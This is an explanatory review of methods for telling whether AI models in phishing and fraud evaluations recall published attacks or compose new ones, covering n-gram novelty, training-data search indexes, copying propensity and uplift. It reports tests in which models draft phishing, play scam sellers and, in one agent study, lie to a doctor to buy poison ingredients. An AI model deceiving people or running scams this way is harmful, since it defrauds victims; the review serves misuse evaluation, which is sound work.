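# Telling real capability from memorised attack text in evaluations of AI phishing and fraud

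## What it means for a model to recall an attack rather than compose one

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to make the reader click a link, pay money or reveal information. Spear phishing is phishing written for one particular person or organisation. *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI's complaint centre received 193,407 reports of phishing and spoofing in 2024, more than of any other kind of complaint, and that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, counted just over a million attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent messages on request, and the review concludes from 36 studies that this lowers the technical barrier for attackers.

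Governments, AI developers and academics test how well models write phishing emails and run frauds. When a model in such a test produces a convincing email, the evaluator does not know whether the model composed it for the situation or repeated, with more or less alteration, an attack published years ago. The score means something different in each case, because a model that only repeats attacks can offer an attacker roughly what a search engine already offers, while a model that composes them could also help with targets and situations that no published attack fits.

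A model may recall some parts of a phishing message and compose others. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI-generated phishing, splits a message into four parts: a pretext, which is the false story that explains why the message was sent; an action for the reader to take; cues that press the reader to comply, such as a deadline; and the object that makes the action possible, usually a link. A model could copy the pretext from a known scam and still adapt the other parts to a new reader.

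### How attack text gets into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in this text as the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that people prefer, and teach it to refuse some requests. The model can reproduce a passage that recurs often enough in the training text, even though its weights are not an archive of web pages.

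The web contains a lot of phishing text, and many of the people who posted it meant well. Universities and banks post samples to warn their students and customers. Victims paste the messages they received into forums. Security firms reprint real emails in their reports, companies publish mock ones for staff training, and researchers share whole collections. Developers filter out harmful material before training, but if a filter keeps a useful page about spotting scams, it also keeps the phishing sample on that page.

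Models can also reproduce material from working scams. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary programming requests on subjects that known scam sites cover, and checked the web addresses in the resulting code with scam detectors. Across four models, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests on which all four earlier models had failed. These models produced malicious addresses at rates from 12.9% to 47.3%, which are high partly because the researchers had picked the hardest requests. The models had no search tool, so the addresses came from their weights. An exact address is about as clear a sign of memorised text as an outsider can get, since one wrong character breaks it, but it is not conclusive. Outsiders cannot search most of these models' training data,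 and a model might construct a plausible address from a product's name that matches one a scammer had registered.

### Three explanations for a good phishing email

In verbatim recall, the model repeats a passage of its training data word for word or nearly so (the next section gives the formal measures of copying). In template reuse, it keeps the structure of known attack text but changes names and details. In composition, it uses general skills to write a message for a situation that no training text covers.

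The difference between recalling and composing shows in a harmless example, a library's note to a member with an overdue book. Under verbatim recall, the model's note matches one on some library's website. Under template reuse, it follows the familiar order of greeting, title, due date and fine, with this member's name and book filled in. Suppose the prompt also says that a flood closed the library last week and that the member has moved abroad. A composed note would offer a workable way to return the book, perhaps by posting it to another branch, while a filled-in template would still direct the member to the closed library's desk.

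The explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes one part of the task and holds the rest fixed.

| What changes | Verbatim recall | Template reuse | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | The text stays the same, or details of an earlier target survive in it | Names and employer change; the story stays, even where new facts contradict it | The story and the request change to suit the new facts |
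| The language | Quality collapses where little attack text exists online in that language | The message reads like a translated original, with institutions or customs that do not belong | Quality follows the model's general writing ability in that language |
| The wording of the request | A small rewording can lose the passage | Quality holds, and the outputs resemble one another | Quality holds, and the outputs vary with the details supplied |

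Some evidence suggests that models do not usually recall attacks verbatim. *PsyScam* (2025), a benchmark of real scams, tested eight models by giving them the first 20, 40 or 60% of a scam message to complete. Their text overlapped very little with the originals. The best score was 0.0219 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. For the one model with results broken down by length, a longer opening made almost no difference, though it ought to help a model that is reciting. The models scored somewhat higher, at about 0.3, on reproducing the originals' psychological techniques, which would fit a looser kind of reuse. The exact figures need some caution because the best score for single shared words is lower than the best score for the longest shared sequence, which should not happen on the usual definitions. The models may also have memorised scam messages that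 were not in the test.

Template reuse has more support, though the evidence is indirect. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun. Of the templates in model-written text, 76% also appeared in the pre-training data, compared with 35% for human-written text, and post-training did not remove these templates. However, such a sequence is much smaller than the plot of a scam, and in *How much do language models copy from their training data* (2021), most generated sentences had an overall structure that no training sentence shared.

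Human attackers also write to templates, which complicates the comparison. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. No theme accounted for more than 21.3% of the emails, but in 73% the attackers asked the recipient to follow a link. A model that composed every message afresh might well end most of them with a link, so a familiar structure is weak evidence of recall. An outdated structure would be better evidence. Among invoice-themed emails, the share requesting offline contact, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025, so an evaluator could check which year's emails a model's output resembles.

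### Why the explanations shade into one another

In the table, memory and skill are alternatives, so whatever survives a change of wording or language looks like skill. An experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) weakens that inference. Models first memorised invented facts, each joining two names with a made-up, meaningless token in place of a phrase like "is the mother of". After 20 passes over 100 such facts for each of five relations, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) correctly answered only 36% of ordinary questions about them.

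The researchers then trained the model for one more pass on 50 of the facts per relation, this time in one ordinary English phrasing. Accuracy on the facts left out of this second round rose to 76%. The model also retrieved memorised facts when questioned in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second round had used only English. Unrelated questions did not bring the facts out. More rote learning led to better generalisation. For facts about authors, a model trained on the list 3 times later answered 35% of reworded questions correctly, and one trained on it 20 times answered 98%. Wu and colleagues saw the gain from the second round in all eight models they tried.

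For phishing, this means that a model that writes a good email in Spanish, or in answer to a newly worded request, might still be relying on English samples it memorised. Success on such a test is evidence against word-for-word copying, but the core of the email may still be memorised. The three explanations are therefore better placed on a scale, which runs from output determined entirely by a single training passage to output that no particular passage influences much. Template reuse covers a wide range in between.

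It is uncertain how far the result generalises. The facts were short and invented, the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the memorised facts became widely usable only after the second round of training. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to mathematics, science or code, and persuasive writing is very different from a list of names. Memorisation also helped less when a question required two separately learned facts. Heavy memorisation raised accuracy from 14% to 36%, but the model reached 95% when the prompt contained both facts. A phishing test that supplies new facts and makes the model combine them probably reveals more about composition than one that only changes the language or phrasing.

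### Two errors, and uplift

An evaluator who counts recall as skill overstates what the model adds, since an attacker can find the same templates online for free. It is also a mistake to dismiss recall as harmless, because copied messages still deceive people and criminals already send them in bulk. When Park and colleagues removed identical and incomplete emails from 3.8 million reports, they discarded nearly a quarter of the collection.

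Uplift is the quantity that connects the two errors. It is what a model adds to an attacker's results beyond what freely available material already gives. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use essentially this definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with ordinary internet search and open literature as the baseline. For a chosen result R:

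uplift = R(attacker with the model and public material) − R(attacker with public material alone)

R might be the click rate (the share of recipients who click the link in a test message), the money taken, or the number of messages an attacker can prepare in an hour, and the uplift can depend heavily on which is chosen. Suppose a free template draws clicks from 10 recipients in 100, and a model's near-copy also draws 10. Uplift in click rate is zero. But if the attacker needs an hour to find and adapt the template and the model needs a minute, uplift in volume is large, and the number of victims may grow with it. The equal click rates are realistic, since generic emails from people and from models drew equal click rates in an experiment on tailoring. An evaluator who counts recall as skill has not subtracted what the template achieves without the model, but dismissing recall altogether overlooks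 the time the model saves.

R must also be something an attacker wants. In their survey of AI-generated phishing, Chen and colleagues note that most studies assess whether the output looks like plausible phishing, and fewer measure clicks, disclosures or payments. They warn against treating convincing text as evidence of effective phishing.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK government's AI institute applies it to bad actors' use of AI for harmful tasks, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, applies it to changes between model versions. For the question of recall, the baseline has to be public material, because a new model can improve a great deal on its predecessor and still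 give an attacker nothing that a search engine would not.

The UK AI Security Institute has built a baseline of this kind into a fraud test. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) put scripted requests about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft to 14 models. An automated grader scored 20,088 evaluations, partly on whether the response went beyond an expert-calibrated estimate of what a web search would yield. In 67.5% of cases it did not. The test estimates uplift only indirectly, because the baseline was a point on a grading scale and not a group of people with a search engine. The 67.5% also includes outright refusals, so it doesn't measure what the models were able to do.

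### Capability and willingness

Capability is what a model can do when a tester draws it out properly, and willingness is whether it goes along with a request. A test that counts only successful attacks mixes the two. Two of the models that Mai and colleagues tested had no working safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, against 5.6% across all models. The gap was narrower for information beyond a web search, where 10.7% of their responses reached the upper levels of the scale, against 7.5% across all models. Refusals seem to have limited the drafting of attacks more than the sharing of information, although the comparison is between different models and not between the same model with and without safeguards.

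Refusals can greatly lower an agent's score. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), which tested agents that operate a phone, GPT-5.4 completed 3 of 50 misuse tasks and refused 38, while four other agents completed between 39 and 48. On a larger set of 144 tasks, success was highest for online fraud and scams, because many of those tasks consist of ordinary steps, such as sending a message, which an agent can do without having memorised an attack.

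A capable model can also score low without refusing. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) measured willingness by having ten models play the seller in a simulated marketplace scam. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 3 and warned the buyer in 4, but it took money in just 25 because it usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Neither result shows that the model could not run the scam. A provider's filter can also block responses from outside the model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports empty-response rates from 0 to 78.6% and cautions that such a filter can raise a safety score without reducing the underlying capability.

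Testers cause some false negatives by evaluating outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of each evaluation. The median paper's model trailed by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, yet roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit covered medicine, law, coding, education and science, not security, but slow publication affects phishing research too.

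Weak testing can make a model look as if it is reusing a template. A tester who asks in one line for a generic email, and supplies nothing about the recipient, will probably get a generic email from a model of any ability. Refusals also distort the comparisons in the table. If a reworded request happens to trigger a refusal, the lower score looks like evidence that the model relied on memorised text. To test for recall, an evaluator has to count refusals and empty responses separately from poor attempts, and give the model enough material to compose with.

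## Searching the training data for copied text

The most direct test for verbatim recall is to look for a model's output in its training data. If a long and unusual passage is there word for word, the model probably learned it from there. Researchers usually measure the overlap as n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a given corpus (a collection of texts):

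n-gram novelty = (n-grams in the text that the corpus lacks) ÷ (all n-grams in the text)

### A calculation by hand

Suppose the corpus has only two sentences: "The library will close early on Friday for repairs" and "Please return your books to the front desk." A model then writes the ten-word sentence "Please return your books early because the library will close." Capitals and punctuation don't affect whether text matches.

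The ten words contain nine pairs. Six of these occur in the corpus, and three do not: "books early", "early because" and "because the". Novelty for n = 2 is therefore 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. The same count for other lengths gives:

| n | n-grams in the sentence | Missing from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

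Novelty rises with n because any run of words that contains a pair missing from the corpus is also missing from it. A novelty score therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives n. At n = 5 the sentence looks wholly original, yet eight of its ten words come from two copied runs of four. Neither corpus sentence asks anyone to return books early because of a closure, so the request is new, but the score measures only the wording.

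### How an index makes the search possible

Real training sets hold trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. That is too much text for a program to scan for every phrase. A ready-made table of phrase counts is also impractical, because its size grows almost exponentially with phrase length. For five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the table would take 28 terabytes.

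*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) searches a corpus using a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. All occurrences of a phrase therefore sit next to each other in the list, as words with the same first letters do in a dictionary. To find them, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle of the list, discards the other half, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The index needs 7 bytes per token, and Liu and colleagues built indexes covering 5 trillion tokens in total. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

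The sorted list also helps when only part of a text occurs in the corpus. The search ends where the full text would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it that occurs anywhere in the corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut to trace the output of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It compares a response with 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. A model can produce a common phrase without having learned it from any particular page.

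SimpleTrace is an open-source program that follows the same procedure for large batches of text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, describe its steps:

1. At each token of the output, the program finds the longest passage starting there that occurs in the training data. It discards passages that lie inside longer ones and, in the mode the researchers used, passages shorter than four tokens.
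2. It scores each passage by multiplying together how frequent its tokens are in the corpus. Long passages and passages with rare words get low scores. The program keeps the lowest-scoring passages, one for every 20 tokens of output, rounded up.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, but only if the merged passage also occurs in the training data. It also looks up the whole output, in case the model copied all of it.

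In the library example, with words as tokens, the first step leaves "please return your books" and "the library will close". For a ten-word output, the second step keeps only one passage. "The" occurs twice in the corpus and every other word once, so "please return your books" has the lower score and is kept. On real data, the second step removes stock phrases such as "thank you for your patience", which match many documents and can't be used to tell where the model learned them.

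Barmina and colleagues checked the program with 360 passages taken from three real corpora. It found all of them and retrieved the right source document for 357. The other three passages each occur in more than ten documents, so the program retrieved different copies.

### Whether models copy more than people do

People also repeat phrases they have read, so a model's novelty score needs to be compared with the score for human writing. Two earlier studies made this comparison, and their results differed for long sequences.

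The older one is RAVEN, the set of analyses in *How much do language models copy from their training data*. It covered three small models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. The researchers gave each model the opening of a document from the same source as its training data, but kept out of training, and compared the model's continuation with the real one. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2 to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs of three words, 17 to 22% were new in the models' text and 31% in the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

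The models still occasionally copied long passages. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced more than 1,000 words of training text. All three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word passage from articles about a yearly boat race. That passage appears 56 times in their training data.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, compared human text with unprompted text from eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They searched for copied text in Pythia's training data, the Pile, which contains 334 billion tokens. The query time of their index, Rusty-DAWG, does not depend on the size of the corpus, but the index takes 29 bytes per token, compared with 7 for a suffix array. In the largest model's output, 8% of two-token sequences did not appear in the Pile, compared with 5% in human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures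 were 93% and 98%. The model's text was less novel than human text for sequences longer than four tokens.

Merrill and colleagues also recorded, at each token, the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that occurs in the corpus. In the library sentence these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and average 2.1. They found averages of 4.74 for human text, 4.18 for the smallest Pythia model and 6.19 for the largest.

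Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of human text. RAVEN used text from each model's test set. Merrill and colleagues tried a similar comparison with held-out documents from the Pile, but a quarter of these supposedly unseen documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% were in it whole. Pythia's output appeared more novel than these documents at every run length. Compared with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected, it was less novel for runs of more than four tokens. RAVEN's human text may also have overlapped with the training data, since its Wikipedia corpus includes 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race alone.

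The models also chose their words differently. RAVEN's models picked each word from the 40 most probable candidates, while Pythia could pick any word. Narrowing the choice makes output less novel, so it can't explain why RAVEN's models produced more novel long runs than people did. But it may well explain why their short runs were less novel than people's. When Merrill and colleagues narrowed Pythia's choices, its short runs became less novel than even the contaminated human text.

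Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data explains the difference in results. Their larger models copied more than their smaller ones, and a larger corpus contains more text to match, though this also raises the number of matches for human writing. Neither team repeated the other's set-up, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

When an evaluator compares a model's phishing emails with human ones, the human emails may also be copied. They have to be newer than the model's training data and freshly written. Attackers resend old messages in bulk, and almost any model would look original compared with recycled emails.

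### Copying with and without a push

Much research on memorisation measures whether a model can reproduce its training data when a tester tries to extract it. PROPME, the framework that Barmina and colleagues built around SimpleTrace, also measures propensity, which is how often the model reproduces that data when no one is trying to extract it. Both measurements use the same model and corpus.

The researchers tested three models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on a further 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them from Dynaword, a Danish corpus, and the rest from Common Pile. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Dolma 3, a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens whose index alone takes up 52 terabytes. The researchers compared DFM Decoder with both of its corpora, which made four pairs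 of model and corpus.

Each model wrote in five settings:

- It received no prompt at all.
- It received one common word, such as "The".
- It received an everyday sentence from a collection written by volunteers.
- It received a sentence close in subject to its training data, from a source it had not seen.
- It received the first 50 tokens of a training document, which is the standard attack for extracting memorised text.

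The researchers removed any everyday or related sentence that occurred in the training data. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday English sentences, so it is not unusual to find a short sentence word for word in a corpus of this size. They then collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting, 200,000 in all.

To compare the settings, they defined a propensity score. Let f be any measure of copying that runs from 0 to 1:

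propensity = f(without a push) ÷ [f(without a push) + f(with a push)]

The propensity score is 0.5 when the model copies equally in both settings, and lower when it copies more under attack. One of the measures Barmina and colleagues use is near-verbatim recall, roughly the share of an output's words that lie in substantial blocks shared with a training document, allowing for small gaps. For Comma, it was 0.0023 with everyday sentences and 0.0291 under attack, so the propensity score is 0.0023 ÷ (0.0023 + 0.0291), or about 0.07. A model that hardly ever copies and one that copies constantly can have the same score, so Barmina and colleagues always report the two underlying values as well.

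The average length of the longest match, in tokens, was as follows.

| Setting | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 35.8 | 10.3 | 26.3 | 53.4 |
| One common word | 29.1 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 26.5 |
| Everyday sentence | 13.9 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Related sentence | 16.2 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| Start of a training document | 32.5 | 30.2 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

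The longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens with natural sentences as prompts, compared with 25 to 32 under attack. Propensity for near-verbatim recall was between 0.02 and 0.20. Matches of at least 50 tokens appeared in 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs after everyday sentences, 1.4 to 2.8% after related ones, and 9.0 to 13.6% under attack.

In three of the four pairs, the models copied about as much without a prompt as under attack, or more. For OLMo 3, 41.4% of unprompted outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens. The exception was DFM Decoder on Common Pile, because the model mostly writes Danish when unprompted. Most of the copied text was boilerplate such as software licences, code and page templates, which recur many times in the training data. But repetition does not explain all of the copying. When the researchers counted only passages whose opening occurs once in the corpus, 6.6% of Comma's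 unprompted outputs still contained a long match, compared with 5.1% under attack.

People usually ask for an email in a sentence, so the settings with natural sentences are the closest to a phishing test. The low rates in those settings fit the earlier evidence that models rarely recite scams. Even a match of 13 to 18 tokens may be ordinary. The prompts do not occur whole in the training data and most were only about a dozen tokens long, yet they contained matches of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average. An output of 256 tokens gives many more chances for a match. A fair comparison would need human text of the same length, which the study did not include.

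Related sentences led to more long matches than everyday ones in all four pairs, and the model had often produced the boilerplate of a genre. For instance, it might add a standard open-access licence notice after an academic sentence. A model that writes a fake company notice could likewise copy a standard confidentiality footer and compose the rest. An evaluator should therefore check which part of an email matches, because a copied footer is weak evidence that the model recalled the pretext.

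Evaluators can miss copying if they check only one output per prompt. When the models answered each everyday sentence ten times, 3.3 to 7.2% of the sentences produced at least one match of 50 tokens or more. Evaluators can also miss copying if they check only the document they have in mind. Under attack, only 1.0 to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document, so most long matches came from elsewhere in the corpus. PsyScam, the benchmark in which models complete real scam messages, compared each completion only with its own original, so it would have missed a model that recited a different scam.

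Further training did little to remove copying. On the same openings from Common Pile, 11.4% of DFM Decoder's outputs contained a long match, compared with 13.6% of Comma's. However, all three models are base models, which have not been post-trained. Barmina and colleagues caution that post-training could make a model more or less likely to copy, and nearly all the models in phishing tests have been post-trained.

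### Why novelty is not skill

A model can get a perfect novelty score by writing nonsense. Merrill and colleagues give the example of the word "n-gram" four times in a row, a sequence that does not occur in Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combined originality, by which they mean the share of unseen n-grams, with a quality score. Both run from 0 to 1, and the combined score is their harmonic mean:

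combined score = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

The harmonic mean of originality and quality stays close to the lower of the two values. Gibberish with originality 1 and quality 0.05 scores about 0.10, and so does a fine but almost entirely copied text with originality 0.05 and quality 1. An ordinary average would give both 0.53. A text with 0.6 on each scores 0.6.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested OLMo and Pythia models on finishing stories, writing lines of poetry and solving practical problems with everyday objects. They used runs of four, five and six words, because the models' training data contains nearly all shorter runs and almost no longer ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded quality. On the practical problems, with runs of five words, the results for OLMo were:

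| Writer | Originality | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| The same model after post-training | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| People | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The two base models were almost equally original, but the larger one solved the problems much better. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often, increased originality throughout, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as the text got worse. GPT-4o's grades correlated only moderately with human grades (0.53 to 0.62), so small differences in quality are not reliable.

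Human readers also separate novelty from good writing. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions in short passages of fiction by people and models. The writers called an expression creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. They judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, and these were often ordinary phrases used at the right moment. In the OLMo models' text, more novel expressions were less likely to suit their context, but this was not the case in human text.

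Fiction rewards surprise more than a business email does, so these exact figures don't carry over to phishing. The problem is probably worse for phishing, since a convincing notice from a bank has to sound like the bank's other notices. The combined score can also understate danger, because an effective email that the model copied would get a low score. It is better suited to measuring whether the model composed something that works.

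### Changed words and closed data

Exact matching finds verbatim recall but can easily miss template reuse. If the model in the library example had written "museum" instead of "library", the run "the library will close" would break into "the" and "will close". Both pieces are shorter than four tokens, so SimpleTrace would discard them, and half of a copied sentence would look original.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* shows the same effect in computer code.

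*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the originals of code snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it did far worse than a rival method, because each new name split the match into short pieces that many unrelated files share.

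A looser search finds some of these cases. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. It builds possible variants of a phrase one word at a time and drops every variant that the corpus does not contain, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. It also allows for added and missing words, and it searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds.

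Yoneda and colleagues used the tolerant search to look for contamination, meaning test items or their solutions that appear in training data. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test questions. The tolerant search flagged 36 more, 29 of which the researchers confirmed by hand. Eleven were templates, such as the same arithmetic problem with different numbers. The gain would probably be larger for phishing, where senders routinely change names and amounts. The program still compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would miss a thorough paraphrase.

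Failing to find a match in the training data is weak evidence that the model composed the text itself. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected runs of 50 tokens that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these runs from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of them. Some of these had remained in the data as near-copies or shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. A well-known scam circulates in many slightly different versions, so a model could learn its wording even if the exact email was never in the training data.

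The largest obstacle to these searches is that they all need the complete training data, which most developers don't publish. Barmina and colleagues note that this rules out even most models whose weights anyone can download. It also rules out the commercial models that phishing studies usually test. Outsiders can search a substitute instead. Barmina and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Aerni and colleagues compared chat models' answers to ordinary requests with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. Up to 15% of the output matched the snapshot in passages of at least 50 characters. Such figures are minimums, because a model may have copied from pages that the snapshot lacks. For phishing, the usual substitute is a collection of known phishing emails, which is far smaller than the web.

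## Comparing AI-written phishing with known phishing emails

Evaluators who can't search a model's training data can compare its emails with a collection of known phishing emails instead. A close match suggests that the model reused a known attack. The strength of this evidence depends on what the collection contains and how the evaluator measures closeness.

Two collections of phishing emails recur in this research. Anyone can download the Nazario set, which is a public archive. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) reviews suspicious emails submitted by its members and shares them through a feed called eCrimeX. Developers are more likely to have trained on the Nazario emails because these are on the open web, so an AI-written email that matches one of them is better evidence of recall than one that matches an APWG email.

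Most other collections are old. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) examined 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same eight collections. All but Nazario consist mostly of emails from before 2010. The collections are in English and often label ordinary spam as phishing. One SpamAssassin message, for example, offers a holiday and a Pentium PC. Almost anything a current model writes will look original compared with emails this old, regardless of what the model has memorised.

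Collections that keep only the body text of emails can also miss the pretext, which is the part of the attack that matters. Park and colleagues found that when a phishing email carries a PDF, the PDF often contains the pretext and the email itself is much shorter.

### Distance from known attacks, or variety

Suppose the collection contains the library notice "Please return your books by Friday". One model writes "Please return your books before Friday", and another writes "Kindly bring back borrowed items before Friday".

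BLEU takes the output's runs of one, two, three and four words and finds the share of each that also occurs in the known text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction if the output is shorter than the known text. For the first model's notice:

BLEU = (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

ROUGE-1 is the share of the known text's individual words that also appear in the output, here 5 of 6, or 0.83. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both, here 5 of 7, or 0.71. The second model's notice shares only the word "Friday" with the original. It scores 0 on BLEU, 0.17 on ROUGE-1 and 0.08 on Jaccard similarity, yet it makes the same request. All three measures compare wording, so, like exact matching, they miss a thoroughly reworded template.

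Perplexity measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Predictable text has low perplexity, whether it is a memorised scam or a routine but original memo.

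Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the output divided by the total number of n-grams. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses it to check that emails written for the same person are not near-duplicates, which is a sensible use. But unlike n-gram novelty, distinct-n doesn't compare the output with an outside corpus, so a model that reproduced a hundred different known scams would also score well.

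Topic clustering sorts emails by subject. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation, groups words that tend to appear in the same emails and ignores their order. Park and colleagues point out that it therefore treats "I give you money" and "you give me money" as the same, although who pays whom is central to a scam.

| Measure | What the evaluator compares | Does it capture distance from known attacks? |
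|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-1 | An output and a known email | Yes, in wording |
| Jaccard similarity | Any two texts | Yes, if one is a known email; between two outputs it captures only variety |
| Perplexity | An output and a scoring model's predictions | Only if the scoring model has learned from known attacks |
| Distinct-n | Parts of the output with one another | No, only variety |
| Topic clustering | Word use across many emails | Yes, in subject, if known emails are among them |

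### Recreating known emails from a description

*From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely commercial chatbots could reproduce known phishing emails. GPT-4 described each of 2,109 emails from eCrimeX, and four chatbots wrote new emails from the descriptions. The researchers then compared these with the originals.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Perplexity |
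|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.60 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 15 |
| Claude | 0.51 | 0.65 | 18 |
| Bard | 0.46 | 0.58 | 20 |

These overlaps are high. GPT-4 averages a BLEU score of 0.54, the same as the library notice with one changed word, though a longer text can reach that score in many ways. Saha Roy and colleagues treat higher overlap as better performance and conclude that all four models appear proficient at writing phishing emails.

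The overlap is weak evidence that the models memorised the emails, because the descriptions they were given came from the emails themselves. One published description repeats the original's subject line word for word and includes the recipient's name, so a writer who had never seen the original would reproduce those words too. In PsyScam, where models saw only a scam's opening, the best BLEU score was about 0.02. This comparison is rough because the models and scams were different, but it suggests that the descriptions produced much of the overlap. Repeating the test with emails newer than the models' training data would help to settle this. If the overlap stayed the same, memory of the particular emails could not explain it.

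### Realism scores that reward resemblance

In *PEEK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, directly on reference collections. They gathered about 70,000 phishing emails, including the Nazario set, kept 13,800 after removing duplicates, close variants and emails of unsuitable length, and used most of these for training. They also trained a second model to tell generated emails from real ones, and used its feedback to make Llama's emails look more real. ChatGPT then scored the generated emails from 0 to 10 for authenticity as phishing.

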